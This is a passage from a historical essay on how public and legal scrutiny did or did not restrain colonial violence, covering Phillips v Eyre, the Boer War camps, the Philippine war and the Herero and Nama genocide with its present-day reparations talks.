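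- It also charged Colonel Alexander Nelson, who had confirmed Gordon's sentence, and Lieutenant Herbert Brand, who had presided at the trial. In April the lord chief justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn, spent about six hours explaining to a grand jury why the proceedings against Gordon had probably been unlawful. The grand jury, which had to approve the charges before a trial could begin, rejected them anyway.
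- In 1868 it accused Eyre of abusing his powers, under an act for the trial of colonial officials. A different judge gave the grand jury a much more favourable view of Eyre's conduct, and it threw out the case.

Prosecutions in Jamaica also failed. A grand jury refused to indict the provost marshal, Gordon Ramsay, who had ordered a man hanged for the way the man looked at him during a flogging. Courts martial acquitted two junior officers accused of killing prisoners.

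### Phillips v Eyre

In the last attempt, Alexander Phillips, a Jamaican, sued Eyre in England for damages over assault, battery and false imprisonment during martial law, as COVE's *Civil suit against Edward John Eyre nullified* recounts. A civil suit did not need a grand jury's consent, but Jamaica's legislature had passed an indemnity act, signed by Eyre himself, that protected officials from being sued or prosecuted for acts done in good faith to suppress the rising.

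The Court of Queen's Bench ruled against Phillips in January 1869. It held that a governor could validly assent to a law in his own favour, according to vLex's *Philips v Eyre*. Phillips appealed, and Mr Justice Willes gave judgment in June 1870. He held that an English court could award damages for a wrong committed abroad only if the act would have given a right to sue had it been done in England, and was not justifiable under the law of the place where it happened. Eyre's acts might have met the first condition, but they failed the second because the indemnity act had made them lawful in Jamaica after the event. Willes accepted that courts should be suspicious of retrospective laws, but he found this one valid.

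The judgment in *Phillips v Eyre* left ministers in London with control over Eyre's immunity, because the Crown could have disallowed the act. The British government had therefore condemned Gordon's execution while leaving in force a law that protected the man responsible. A University of Kent text on the case warns students that law reports leave out much of the story behind a dispute. Lawyers continued to cite the case for more than a century, usually for its rule on accidents and injuries abroad.

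Eyre lost his post and never governed a colony again. He spent about four years defending himself, though the government paid his legal costs in 1872 and later gave him a governor's pension. Nelson became a lieutenant-general, a knight and the lieutenant-governor of Guernsey. A governor looking at their careers would have seen that he might well be dismissed but was very unlikely to go to prison.

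### What changed in Jamaica and in the law

The largest change came before the commissioners arrived, when Eyre persuaded the frightened Assembly to abolish itself in the last weeks of 1865. Jamaica became a Crown colony in 1866, ruled by a governor and a council he appointed. The planters lost their parliament, and so did the few black and mixed-race politicians who had won seats in it. Storks governed the island until August 1866, when Sir John Peter Grant replaced him. Grant set up district courts that were cheaper and easier for poor people to use, which addressed one of the grievances the commissioners had identified. Elected members did not return until 1884. Repression on the scale of 1865 did not recur in Jamaica, but neither did a comparable rising, so it is hard to know how far Eyre's disgrace restrained his successors.

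The inquiry had a clearer effect on the rules for martial law. Cardwell wrote in his despatch that martial law was not for punishing people or setting an example, and that severity was justified only while it was absolutely necessary to restore safety. In 1867 his successor, Lord Carnarvon, told governors that no colony should have a standing law allowing its government to suspend ordinary law at will. Later critics of martial law could quote Cockburn's address to the grand jury as an authority, but Parliament never turned it into a statute, even though the grand jury that rejected the charges had asked for a clearer law.

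Governors could still declare martial law in an emergency and ask a colonial legislature for an indemnity afterwards. *Responsible government in the Dominions* quotes a 1907 decision by the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, in a case from Natal in southern Africa. The judges refused to hear the appeal because an act of Natal had settled the question, and said they had no power to consider whether the act was wise.

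## The South African and Philippine wars, 1899–1902

On the evening of 18 May 1900, Londoners learned that British troops had reached Mafeking, a small town in southern Africa where Boer forces had besieged a garrison for seven months. The Boers were white farmers, mostly of Dutch descent, and their two republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, had been at war with Britain since October 1899. The celebrations that followed the news gave English the verb "to maffick". Hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to Willis, in *Who was Guilty of Starting the Boer War*, and war news raised the *Daily Mail*'s sales to a record million.

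Contemporaries called this mood jingoism, an aggressive popular enthusiasm for war or empire. The word came from a music-hall song of 1878, when many Britons wanted to fight Russia. In 1900 the public mostly wanted victories, rather than revenge as in 1857. Price's *Introduction* to his study of the war and the working class argues that early defeats had exaggerated its patriotism.

Jingoism made it dangerous to oppose the South African war in Britain. In March 1900 a crowd in Scarborough attacked property belonging to the Rowntrees, a Quaker family, after Joshua Rowntree invited a critic of the war to a reception. When David Lloyd George, a Liberal MP, tried to speak in Birmingham in December 1901, thousands of people besieged the town hall. He escaped disguised as a policeman, and at least one man died in the riot.

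The Conservative government called an election in the autumn of 1900, when it seemed to have won the war. Its supporters told voters that every seat the government lost was a seat gained by the Boers, and Germany's government tried a similar appeal in 1907. The Conservatives and their allies won about 400 of the 670 seats, but that was slightly fewer than they had won in 1895, before the war, and they took only just over half the votes.

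Historians disagree about whether working people shared the enthusiasm. *The Boer War*, a chapter on the war's effect on British society, lists the usual evidence that many did: they volunteered for the army, sang patriotic songs, celebrated Mafeking, broke up meetings and voted for the government. *Re-Staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill* treats Richard Price's 1972 book as the landmark challenge to this view. Price argued that clerks and students were prominent in the crowds, that working men's clubs showed little interest in the war, and that many workers enlisted because they needed a job. *Epic sieges Boer and British participation and Imperial perspectives* disagrees with him, citing the extraordinary scenes across the English-speaking empire after the relief of Mafeking.

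A cheering crowd is weak evidence of support for violence against civilians, since many people were glad that the garrison had survived, and the army had not yet begun systematically burning farms. But Price's argument gives little reason to expect that the public would restrain the army. If workers were indifferent, ministers had no more to fear from them than if they had been enthusiastic.

### Emily Hobhouse and the camps

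By June 1900 Britain had captured both Boer capitals, but the Boers kept fighting as guerrillas. Lord Roberts, the British commander, ordered his troops to burn the nearest homestead whenever guerrillas attacked a railway. Lord Kitchener, who succeeded him in November, cleared whole districts. The historian Fransjohan Pretorius, in the University of Pretoria's *Concentration camps in the South African War*, estimates that about 30,000 Boer homesteads were destroyed. The army moved the families into tented camps, mostly beside railways. Although it did not intend to kill them, it had made little provision for housing so many people, and measles, pneumonia and typhoid spread quickly.

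At first the families of men who were still fighting received less food. Some of their small children got no meat five days a week, as Lloyd George told the Commons (Hansard, *Motion for Adjournment*, 1901). Van Heyningen writes in *A tool for modernisation* (2010) that many camp superintendents refused to apply the Transvaal's reduced ration scale, and that officials abandoned it within a month. But inspectors still found a group of inmates on half rations at Vryburg that August, after ministers had promised Parliament they would end the practice.

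Emily Hobhouse, a clergyman's daughter who belonged to an anti-war committee, reached the Bloemfontein camp in January 1901 with relief supplies. Sir Alfred Milner, the high commissioner, would not let her travel further north. She returned to Britain in May and met the war secretary, St John Brodrick, on 4 June. Hobhouse recalls in *June to December* telling him that most of the inmates were prisoners, and that new arrivals overwhelmed every attempt to improve conditions. Her short report was published about two weeks later.

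On 14 June Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader, said in a speech that Britain was fighting by "methods of barbarism", according to South African History Online. The phrase angered the wing of his party that supported the war. Three days later Lloyd George raised the camps in the Commons. Kitchener had by then confirmed a newspaper's figures for one camp, where people were dying at a rate of 450 per 1,000 a year. The Speaker stopped Lloyd George from discussing farm burning because the motion covered only conditions in the camps. The Commons rejected the motion by 252 votes to 149.

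Hobhouse's opponents accused her of helping the enemy. When she tried to return to South Africa in October 1901, the authorities refused to let her leave the ship freely at Cape Town and deported her. In March 1902 an MP complained that people who could not have read her report had stirred up violent mobs to stop her from being heard (Hansard, *South African War concentration camps*). He said it had become "a matter of party loyalty" to claim that all was well in the camps, and that officials had taken less care as a result.

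### The Fawcett Commission

In July 1901 the government appointed six women to inspect the camps, led by Millicent Fawcett, a campaigner for women's suffrage who supported the war. It left out Hobhouse, who later counted the children who died during the delay. She found that 576 died in the month it took to choose the members, 1,124 in the next month while they prepared and travelled, and 1,545 in the month after that, much of which they spent on the way to Mafeking and at some of the healthier camps.

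The commissioners were more critical than ministers probably expected. They visited 33 camps and interviewed Boer women without officials present. They wanted boilers for drinking water, equipment for disinfecting typhoid patients' linen, cheap bedsteads and an extra half-pound of rice per person each week. The Spectator (1902) noted that they also wanted to divide the camps into smaller units but keep the pass system, which restricted people's movements. Their aim was to improve the camps, whereas Hobhouse had written that keeping them going was "murder of the children".

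Inspection alone did little at the Mafeking camp. The commissioners asked for a long list of improvements in August 1901, when the camp seemed relatively healthy. Its worst mortality came shortly afterwards, according to the University of Cape Town's *Mafeking*. The commissioners returned in November and found that officials had made almost none of the improvements. More than 500 people had died in ten weeks. The camp doctor had asked for help, but his superiors told him that larger camps managed with one doctor. He took this as a reproach and stopped asking.

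### Why fewer people died

| Month | Children, deaths per 1,000 a year | White inmates of all ages, deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| June 1901 | 159 | – |
| July | 296 | – |
| August | 354 | – |
| September | 433 | – |
| October | 572 | 344 |
| November | 469 | – |
| December | 388 | – |
| January 1902 | 262 | 160 |
| February | – | 69 |
| May | – | 20 |

The children's figures come from speeches by two MPs in March 1902. One MP called his figures "the death-rate for all the camps", but they are too high to include adults. The children's figures for December and January cover only the two former republics. The figures for all ages come from the Anglo-Boer War website's *Concentration camps*. An annual rate of 344 per 1,000 means that about 29 in every 1,000 people died that month. The January figure is uncertain. Hansard (1902) records that another speaker gave 189, and that Joseph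 Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, admitted that the first figures telegraphed for January and February appeared to be wrong.

Children's death rates more than tripled in the four months after Hobhouse's report, then fell quickly. Chamberlain told the Commons that they had fallen because the measles epidemic had worn itself out. He had a reason to prefer this explanation, because if better management was saving lives in 1902, bad management had probably caused deaths in 1901. But he was partly right. Measles caused over 40 per cent of deaths in the Transvaal camps, and van Heyningen finds that camps founded earlier generally had their worst months earlier, as one would expect if the disease ran out of people to infect. The superintendent of the Transvaal camps wrote that "the weak and emaciated have largely died out". Kitchener had also told his columns in December 1901 to stop bringing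 families to the camps, which left many to fend for themselves in devastated country.

Measles cannot explain the whole fall. Chamberlain compared the camps with Malta, but Lloyd George replied that Malta's death rate in the six worst months of an epidemic was 124 per 1,000, against 416 per 1,000 among children in the camps over six months. Typhoid and dysentery, which clean water could prevent, also killed people. Management clearly mattered at Norvals Pont, where a strict superintendent impressed both Hobhouse and the commissioners. Measles reached the camp, but the death rate there stayed well below average. At Bethulie, where the superintendent was inept and some of the doctors drank, 1,370 people died in a camp that held about 3,000.

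Pretorius thinks the death rate would have been higher without Hobhouse and the Fawcett Commission, and credits Milner too, who took over the camps from the army in November 1901. Van Heyningen gives most of the credit to public health measures. Britain sent perhaps 50 doctors and more than 100 nurses, and engineers laid pipes and dug wells. *A System Steadily Perfected* adds that Chamberlain brought in two officers who had run plague and famine camps in India.

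These explanations overlap, because the campaign prompted many of the reforms. After reading Hobhouse's report, the physiologist J. S. Haldane calculated that the women's rations were too small, and the Colonial Office's expert agreed. The epidemic would probably have eased by early 1902 even without the campaign and the reforms, but the camps would have remained much deadlier. If reform lowered the death rate by even 100 per 1,000 a year, it saved more than 800 lives a month among 100,000 people.

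About 28,000 white inmates had died by the end of the war. Nobody was punished for the camps. Parliament voted Kitchener £50,000, and the king made him a viscount.

### The camps for Black Africans

The army also cleared Black Africans from the land, partly so that the Boers could not get food from them, and housed them in 66 separate camps. Many of the men worked for the army, and families with no one in its service paid double for maize. At least 14,154 people died in these camps. Van Heyningen says the total may have been 20,000 or more, but most of the records have been destroyed.

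In June 1901 the MP C. P. Scott asked for death returns from the white camps and, where practicable, from the "native camps" (Hansard, 1901). His next request covered only white inmates, and Brodrick promised a monthly return of "white persons" (Hansard, 1901). A telegram reproduced in The National Archives' *The South African War* shows that Kitchener was already sending London some figures for "coloured" inmates. Hobhouse had not visited the Black camps, and the Fawcett Commission did not inspect them. In March 1902 the Aborigines' Protection Society asked Chamberlain for an inquiry, but he did not order one.

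South African History Online gives 2,534 deaths among 97,986 people in the Black camps in January 1902. That is an annual rate of about 310 per 1,000, nearly twice the rate in the white camps. In February the rate was about 174, compared with 69 in the white camps. In May, 523 people died in the Black camps, according to South African History Online's *523 people die in the Black concentration camps*, and the death rate there was probably still more than twice the white rate.

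The death rate fell in the Black camps too, without a public campaign on their behalf. This supports Chamberlain's claim that the epidemic was ending, but the rate fell more slowly there, which suggests that reform helped the white inmates. The comparison isn't exact, because the Black camps opened later and had worse food and shelter from the start, and officials made some improvements there too.

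### The American war in the Philippines

In June 1901 Lloyd George reminded the Commons that President William McKinley had condemned Spain for forcing Cuban civilians into camps. Six months later the American army was forcing Filipino civilians into camps.

The United States bought the Philippines from Spain in a treaty signed in December 1898, although Filipino revolutionaries under Emilio Aguinaldo had already declared independence. Opponents of annexation had founded the Anti-Imperialist League in Boston in November 1898. Its supporters included the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, the union leader Samuel Gompers and later the novelist Mark Twain. Many of them believed that nobody should be governed without consent, but some opponents of annexation, especially in the South, objected because they did not want Filipinos to become Americans. The Senate approved the treaty with one vote more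 than it needed, two days after fighting broke out between American and Filipino troops in February 1899.

Army censors in Manila controlled the news, so the League relied on soldiers' letters home. In 1899 it collected them in a pamphlet that included accounts of men burning villages and killing prisoners. General Elwell Otis, the commander, sent newspaper cuttings of such letters to the writers' officers, who often obtained retractions. A Kansas private, Charles Brenner, refused to withdraw his claim that an officer had ordered prisoners shot. The army considered a court martial but dropped the idea when a legal officer warned that the evidence might implicate others.

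In 1900 the Democratic candidate for president, William Jennings Bryan, called imperialism the most important issue. McKinley beat him by 292 electoral votes to 155. This doesn't prove that voters approved of the war, because the economy was doing well and Bryan also wanted to change the currency. Bryan hadn't consistently opposed annexation either, since he had urged Democrats to ratify the treaty that provided for it. Filipino guerrillas had hoped he would win, and many lost heart when he didn't. That December the U.S. army adopted harsher rules for dealing with guerrillas and the civilians who helped them.

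### The Senate hearings and General Smith

The Senate's Committee on the Philippines began hearings in January 1902, after reports of torture increased. Its chairman, Henry Cabot Lodge, supported the war and kept the public out but let in the news agencies. William Howard Taft, the islands' civil governor, acknowledged that soldiers had sometimes used the "water cure". They forced water into a prisoner until his stomach swelled, then pressed the water out and questioned him again. Charles Riley, a former sergeant whose letter home had appeared in a newspaper, described seeing soldiers do this to a town's mayor. The committee called no Filipino witnesses. It stopped taking evidence in June and never issued a report on the conduct of the war.

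The most damaging evidence came from a court martial in Manila. In September 1901 townspeople and guerrillas at Balangiga, on the island of Samar, had killed 48 American soldiers. Brigadier General Jacob Smith then told Major Littleton Waller to take no prisoners and make the interior of Samar "a howling wilderness". When Waller asked for an age limit, Smith told him to kill everyone aged ten or over who was capable of bearing arms. Waller reportedly told his men not to make war on women and children. In the spring of 1902 he was tried for executing eleven Filipino porters without trial. He revealed Smith's order in his defence and was acquitted.

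Smith's order horrified American newspapers, including some that supported the war. The army court-martialled him for "conduct to the prejudice of good order and military discipline", not for murder. The court convicted him and sentenced him to be admonished. President Theodore Roosevelt then forced him to retire. A captain convicted for the water cure Riley described was suspended for a month and fined $50.

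These scandals did little to reduce the violence, because the main guerrilla leaders on Samar and in Batangas had surrendered or been captured by the end of April. In Batangas, where the army had forced much of the population into guarded zones, thousands of people died, mostly of disease. No American commission went there to count the dead or recommend ways to prevent disease. Roosevelt declared the war over on 4 July, and his party kept control of Congress that November. Smith's disgrace did not deter another massacre. In March 1906 American troops killed at least 600 people, including women and children, in a volcanic crater at Bud Dajo in the southern Philippines, and Roosevelt congratulated their commander.

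### What the two campaigns could change

Britain and the United States both won their wars, although Merom argues that democracies find such brutality hard to sustain. British campaigners could offer ministers a way to save lives without giving up the war. Bedsteads and doctors cost little by comparison, and monthly death figures let the opposition see whether these measures were working. Ministers also wanted the Boers to accept British rule, and Lloyd George warned them that men would forgive injuries to themselves more readily than the deaths of their children. American critics had no regular death figures to press their government with, only evidence of torture by particular soldiers. The government could answer that evidence by punishing a few men lightly and calling the other cases exceptions.

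Race also affected whom people were willing to help. American soldiers and newspapers commonly described Filipinos as savages, while Hobhouse could ask British readers to imagine themselves as Boer mothers. But the two wars differed in many other ways, so the South African camps are better evidence. The same army held Black and white inmates, who caught many of the same diseases, but a commission inspected only the white inmates' camps. The peace terms of May 1902 gave the Boers £3 million to help restore their farms, and put off any decision on votes for Black Africans until the former republics had self-government, when white voters would decide.

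## The Herero and Nama genocide and the German election of 1907

On 17 March 1904 August Bebel, the leader of Germany's Social Democrats, read soldiers' letters aloud in the Reichstag, the national parliament. The soldiers were fighting the Herero, a cattle-herding people in German South West Africa, now Namibia. One wrote that the latest order was to bring in no prisoners and shoot everyone (quoted in Grawe, 2020, *The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide*). The war was only two months old, so news of the violence had reached Germany quickly.

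German men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, which had to approve government spending. The Reichstag could therefore refuse to pay for a war, but it could not dismiss a general or the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, because Kaiser Wilhelm II commanded the army and appointed the chancellor.

### The war and Trotha's order

The Herero rose on 12 January 1904 under their chief Samuel Maharero, after years of losing land and cattle to German settlers and traders. They killed more than 100 Germans, mostly men. Many people in Germany took the killings as proof of African savagery and wanted the army to crush the rebels by any means, according to The Independent's review of *The Kaiser's Holocaust* by David Olusoga and Caspar W. Erichsen.

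The governor, Theodor Leutwein, hoped to negotiate once he had won a few battles. He wrote to Bülow that in colonial wars "the diplomat must always stand next to the commander". In May the Kaiser gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in East Africa and China and did not want to negotiate.

On 11 August Trotha tried to surround the Herero, who had gathered with their families and cattle at the Waterberg plateau. They broke out and fled into the Omaheke, a dry region to the east. German troops followed and drove them from the waterholes. Soldiers found people who had died of thirst beside holes the Herero had dug for water. The General Staff's official history, published in 1906, said the waterless Omaheke was to complete the annihilation of the Herero people that German weapons had begun.

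Some historians conclude that Trotha had planned to drive the Herero into the desert. Bachmann, in *Genocidal Empires*, thinks the army invented this plan afterwards to hide a failure, because officers wrote in their diaries at the time that the encirclement had gone wrong. But he has no doubt that Trotha wanted to annihilate the Herero as a nation, as Trotha wrote in his diary.

On 2 October Trotha announced that his troops would shoot any Herero man found in German territory, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle". He said he would no longer spare women and children and would drive them back to their people or have them shot at. He expected his soldiers to take no more male prisoners as a result. *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, in German History in Documents and Images, includes his added instructions to the troops to fire over the heads of women and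 children so that they ran away. He was concerned for the German soldier's good name, but people who fled back into the Omaheke often died there.

### How Berlin withdrew the order

Trotha sent Berlin frequent telegrams about the fighting, but he enclosed this proclamation in a letter of 4 October to Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff. Schlieffen wrote to Bülow about it on 23 November. He agreed with Trotha's aim of annihilating the Herero or driving them out, but did not think Trotha had the means. That left little choice but to persuade the Herero to surrender, which they were unlikely to do while the army had orders to shoot them.

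Bülow wrote to the Kaiser the next day, asking him to withdraw the order. He gave four reasons:

- The order contradicted Christian and humane principles.
- The army could not carry it out.
- It made no economic sense, because the colony's farms and mines needed African workers.
- It would damage Germany's reputation among civilised nations.

It is hard to know which of these arguments mattered most to Bülow. The Kaiser had shown little interest in the Herero, so Bülow may have included the practical arguments mainly to persuade him. The Kaiser gave way at the end of November, but settling the wording took more than another week. On 9 December the General Staff telegraphed Trotha, ordering him to spare Herero who surrendered, except for leaders and those guilty of killings.

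German History in Documents and Images says that the order caused a public outcry in Germany. Bülow responded so quickly that a campaign against the order probably did not force him to act. But Bebel and others had been criticising the war since the spring, and Bülow cared what foreigners would think. He evidently expected trouble if the order stood, so the prospect of public criticism may have influenced him.

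Grawe shows that the General Staff then protected Trotha from ministers and the public. It shared his views and was embarrassed that Africans had inflicted unexpected losses on a German army. One night Schlieffen took away a draft report to the Reichstag that displeased him and brought it back at three in the morning, completely rewritten. Trotha assured Bülow that his soldiers had never intentionally killed women and children.

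The historian Jonas Kreienbaum, whom Grawe cites, argues that even Germany's weak checks and balances were enough to stop the extermination. Grawe objects that many Herero continued to die of thirst because the army kept its cordon around the Omaheke.

### The camps

In December Bülow ordered camps for the Herero who surrendered. He also accepted the help of the Rhenish Missionary Society, a Protestant body that had worked among the Herero for decades. Missionaries persuaded about 12,000 people to come out of hiding. The army then put most of them in prison camps and made them build railways and harbours.

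By then Germany was also at war with the Nama, who lived in the south of the colony. Their leader Hendrik Witbooi had supplied men to fight the Herero but turned against the Germans in October 1904. In April 1905 Trotha offered to spare Nama who surrendered and threatened the rest with the fate of the Herero.

By the army's own count, 7,682 of some 17,000 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907, about 45 per cent. The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz. Prisoners from the warm interior lived there in flimsy shelters in the cold sea wind, with poor food, and many developed scurvy. Of 1,795 prisoners sent there from September 1906, 1,032 had died by April 1907. Missionaries asked for the prisoners to be moved to the mainland, but the commander, Berthold von Deimling, refused. His successor, Ludwig von Estorff, moved them in April because he would not take responsibility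 for what he called hangman's work.

Grawe warns against equating these camps with the Nazi extermination camps, and officials did want the inmates' labour. But Berlin had only told the army to stop shooting people who surrendered. It left the same army in charge of feeding them, and nobody had to publish monthly death rates, as the British government did for white inmates in South Africa. No German equivalent of Emily Hobhouse visited Shark Island. The Mail & Guardian contrasts the lasting anger over the British camps with how thoroughly people forgot the German ones.

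### How many died

nex24's *Herero-Völkermord* (2026) gives the usual estimates: 60,000 to 80,000 Herero before the war, of whom 16,000 to 20,000 survived, and about 20,000 Nama, of whom about half survived. Those figures imply between 40,000 and 64,000 Herero deaths and about 10,000 Nama deaths. Nobody took a census before the war, so the pre-war numbers come from guesses by missionaries and officials. The low survivor numbers come from later German counts, including one in 1911 that found about 15,000 Herero. Such counts missed people who had escaped to British territory, so subtracting the counts from the pre-war guesses overstates the deaths a little.

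Many news reports give a total of 100,000 deaths, which is too high to fit these estimates unless the pre-war population was larger or the total includes other peoples, such as the San and Damara. Some writers have argued that there were far fewer Herero before the war, and so fewer deaths. Grawe thinks the losses cannot be determined with certainty. These doubts concern the scale of the killing much more than the evidence of Trotha's intentions.

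### The parties and the war budget

The Social Democrats abstained when the Reichstag first approved money for the war in January 1904, then became the war's strongest critics. The blog of the publisher Sea Lion Press quotes Bebel calling the conduct of the war "not only barbaric, but bestial". Conservative newspapers nicknamed him "Bebel the Herero".

The Catholic Centre party held 100 seats and usually gave Bülow his majority. Matthias Erzberger, one of its youngest deputies, began exposing colonial scandals in 1905. He attacked the overpriced contracts of the firms that supplied and shipped the troops, and publicised officials' cruelty in other German colonies. His party listened to Catholic missionaries, but much of his case was about waste. According to Lahmann's *The Emergence of a Pro-colonial German Reichstag 1907*, Germany had sent 14,500 soldiers and spent more than 400 million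 marks by 1906. The public was worried about the growing number of German deaths.

The Conservatives, the National Liberals and pressure groups such as the German Colonial Society took the other side and treated the war as a matter of national honour. The Protestant missions took a middle position, accepting German rule but blaming traders and settlers for provoking the Herero. Settlers accused the missionaries of siding with the rebels.

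In 1906 the government asked for another 29 million marks for the troops. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Der Reichstag und die „Hottentottenwahl“ von 1907* reports that the government also wanted money for a railway with a military purpose. The Centre offered a smaller sum and wanted troop numbers cut quickly. On 13 December the Reichstag rejected the request by 177 votes to 168, and Bülow dissolved it the same day.

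This was the strongest power the Reichstag had, but deputies used it more than two years after Trotha's order, when most of the Herero who would die in the war were already dead. The 29 million marks were also only about 7 per cent of what the war had cost. Bülow could have accepted the Centre's compromise, but he wanted to regain the Kaiser's confidence and to show that he could govern without the Centre.

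### The election of January 1907

Germans voted on 25 January, with run-offs in February, in what people called the "Hottentot election", after the colonists' insulting name for the Nama. Bülow asked voters to support the nation against the Social Democrats, whom he called enemies of monarchy and property, and against the unreliable Centre. The Navy League, a mass organisation that campaigned for a bigger fleet, distributed pamphlets for his side. The parties that supported him became known as the Bülow bloc.

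| Party | Position on the war budget | Votes, 1903 | Votes, 1907 | Seats, 1903 | Seats, 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | against | 32% | 29% | 81 | 43 |
| Centre | against | 20% | 19% | 100 | 105 |
| Conservative parties | for | 13% | 14% | 75 | 84 |
| National Liberals | for | 14% | 15% | 51 | 54 |
| Left liberals | for | 9% | 11% | 36 | 49 |

(Counts of seats differ slightly, depending on where one puts independents. Poles and other smaller parties held the rest of the 397 seats.)

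Lahmann writes that the election returned an overwhelmingly pro-colonial Reichstag. The pro-colonial bloc had about 220 seats, but votes had shifted much less than seats. The Social Democrats won about 250,000 more votes than in 1903 and the Centre about 240,000 more. Their combined share still fell from 51 to 48 per cent because turnout rose from 76 to 85 per cent and most of the extra voters chose other parties. The Social Democrats lost nearly half their seats because the bloc parties supported each other's candidates in run-offs. Old constituency boundaries also favoured the countryside over the cities where Social Democratic voters lived.

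Bebel told the new Reichstag that his party and the Centre had together won a million and a quarter more votes than the "Hottentot bloc", as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported. He was exaggerating. The two parties led the bloc's main parties by a little under a million votes, and by less when the bloc's smaller allies are counted.

The campaign was about socialism, Catholics and national pride as much as Africa, and Bülow himself had withdrawn Trotha's order, so it would be wrong to read these results as a vote for extermination. Catholics mostly stayed loyal to the Centre, whatever they thought of the colonies. The patriotic mood soon passed, and in 1912 the Social Democrats won 35 per cent of the vote and 110 seats.

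But many Germans admired what the army had done. The General Staff evidently expected its account of the Omaheke to impress readers. Gustav Frenssen's *Peter Moor's Journey to Southwest Africa*, a novel that justified the killing as the work of a superior people, was a bestseller when it appeared in 1906. British voters in the patriotic election of 1900 had gone to the polls before the worst of the violence, but German voters had had almost three years to hear Bebel's accusations. Probably few of them wanted the Herero dead, but most who disliked the killing did not care enough to change their votes. Politicians would have learned that they could lose seats by opposing a colonial war and were unlikely to lose any by defending one.

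Prisoners were still dying on Shark Island when the Kaiser opened the new Reichstag. He thanked "the brave men who have upheld the glory of the German military", according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser Opens the Reichstag (1907)*.

Nobody stood trial for the killing. The Kaiser gave Trotha the Pour le Mérite, Prussia's highest military decoration, in August 1905. Because the Nama were still fighting, Trotha came home that autumn in some disgrace, and the army retired him.

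### Dernburg's reforms

The critics lost the election but had already obtained a new colonial administration. In September 1906, amid the scandals Erzberger had exposed, Bülow put the banker Bernhard Dernburg in charge of the colonies. The next year Dernburg became head of a separate Colonial Office. He toured Germany during the election campaign, telling businessmen that the colonies could be profitable. He called Africans the colonies' most valuable asset and argued that it was bad business to destroy them.

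Dernburg's reforms had the most effect in German East Africa. The Maji Maji rising there, from 1905 to 1907, had ended in a famine that killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps far more. Dernburg supported a governor who encouraged Africans to grow crops for sale, restricted flogging and regulated how planters recruited workers. Settlers hated this policy, and Dernburg resigned in 1910.

In South West Africa the change was mostly in the other direction. The Kaiser had already confiscated the land of the Herero and most of the Nama. In August 1907 the colony's government required every African over seven to carry a pass, and forbade Africans to own land, cattle or horses without the governor's permission. Anyone without work could be punished as a vagrant. The Herero could therefore no longer live by herding and had to work for the settlers.

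Mass killing on the scale of 1904–07 did not recur in Germany's colonies before Germany lost them in the First World War. Erzberger and Bebel deserve some credit for the reforms. But ministers had also learned from two rebellions how expensive brutality could be, and few people were left in South West Africa who could rebel again.

### Army habits or popular racism

In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), the historian Isabel Hull attributes the genocide mainly to the German army's way of waging war. Its officers believed in winning by annihilating the enemy in a decisive battle, and when that failed they turned to more extreme violence instead of negotiating. Other armies had similar habits, but in Germany civilians could stop a general only through the Kaiser. A HistoryNet review of the book connects the same military culture with the German army's crimes in the Second World War.

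Other historians put more weight on racism and popular support. Jürgen Zimmerer argues that Trotha arrived intending a war of racial destruction. Bolaños, in *Wo is heute das Volk der Herero*, describes the school of thought that sees a direct path from Windhoek, the colony's capital, to Auschwitz, and counts Hull among those who see continuity with the Nazis, though for a different reason. Matthias Häussler, who also stresses the brutality of ordinary soldiers and settlers, thinks Trotha at first wanted a military victory and turned to extermination when he failed to win one.

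The story of the order fits Hull's account well. Trotha said he had acted on his own, several of his officers disapproved, and the chancellor objected within a day of Schlieffen's letter. But the soldiers whose letters Bebel read wrote them before Trotha was appointed. Hull could answer that these soldiers had learned the same military habits, though her account has more difficulty explaining the laws of 1907, which civilians wrote. Stronger civilian control would probably have saved many Herero in the autumn of 1904, but it would not have returned their land, which the civilians also wanted for settlers.

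In a paper on colonial violence in several countries, Gewald argues that the violence took a different form where civil society could intervene to check it. Germany had a large opposition party, a fairly free press and missionaries in the colony, but their criticism reached the army only through a chancellor who depended on the Kaiser.

### Germany's acknowledgement and the talks with Namibia

A German minister apologised in 2004, and formal talks with Namibia began in 2015. In a joint declaration announced in May 2021, Germany acknowledged that the killings were genocide "from today's perspective" and offered €1.1 billion in development aid over 30 years. taz's *Genozidgedenken in Namibia* reports that the German Foreign Office said this gave nobody a legal claim to compensation, and that no money had been paid by December 2025. The German government worries about setting a precedent for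 its other former colonies.

Many Herero and Nama rejected the declaration because it offered aid instead of reparations and because they had wanted to negotiate for themselves. The declaration also met strong opposition in Namibia's parliament. Al Jazeera reported in Arabic that Germany has since stopped treating €1.1 billion as its final offer.

In April 2026 Namibia's president, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, said that the declaration was "within reach" and that she expected to conclude the matter by the end of the year (allAfrica's *Namibia*). She promised to put the declaration before parliament. A month later a delegation of Namibian parliamentarians complained in Berlin that the talks had stalled and demanded to take part (nex24).

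In October the Bundestag, Germany's parliament today, debated two opposition motions for half an hour. The Left party wanted reparations paid directly to descendants, and the Greens wanted an official apology and the return of human remains. Members sent both motions to the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to UA.News' *Bundestag refers Namibia reparations proposals to committee*. Jaura (2026) reports in *Germany's Colonial Reckoning Returns to the Bundestag* that Herero and Nama leaders watched from the visitors' gallery. One was a great-grandson of Cornelius Frederick, a Nama leader who died on Shark Island. Germany and Namibia still had no final agreement.

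## The campaign against the Congo Free State, 1890–1908

The Reichstag could refuse to pay for a colonial war, but no parliament had even that power over the Congo Free State, because the state belonged personally to King Leopold II of Belgium. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and needed his ministers' consent there, but he ruled the Congo, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium, by decree. He had persuaded the great powers to recognise the new state around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on free trade in the region and promised to improve the lives of its inhabitants. According to Hansard's *Congo Free State*, the British MP Sir Charles Dilke later recalled an assurance that the king's association had "no commercial character".

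### How the rubber system worked

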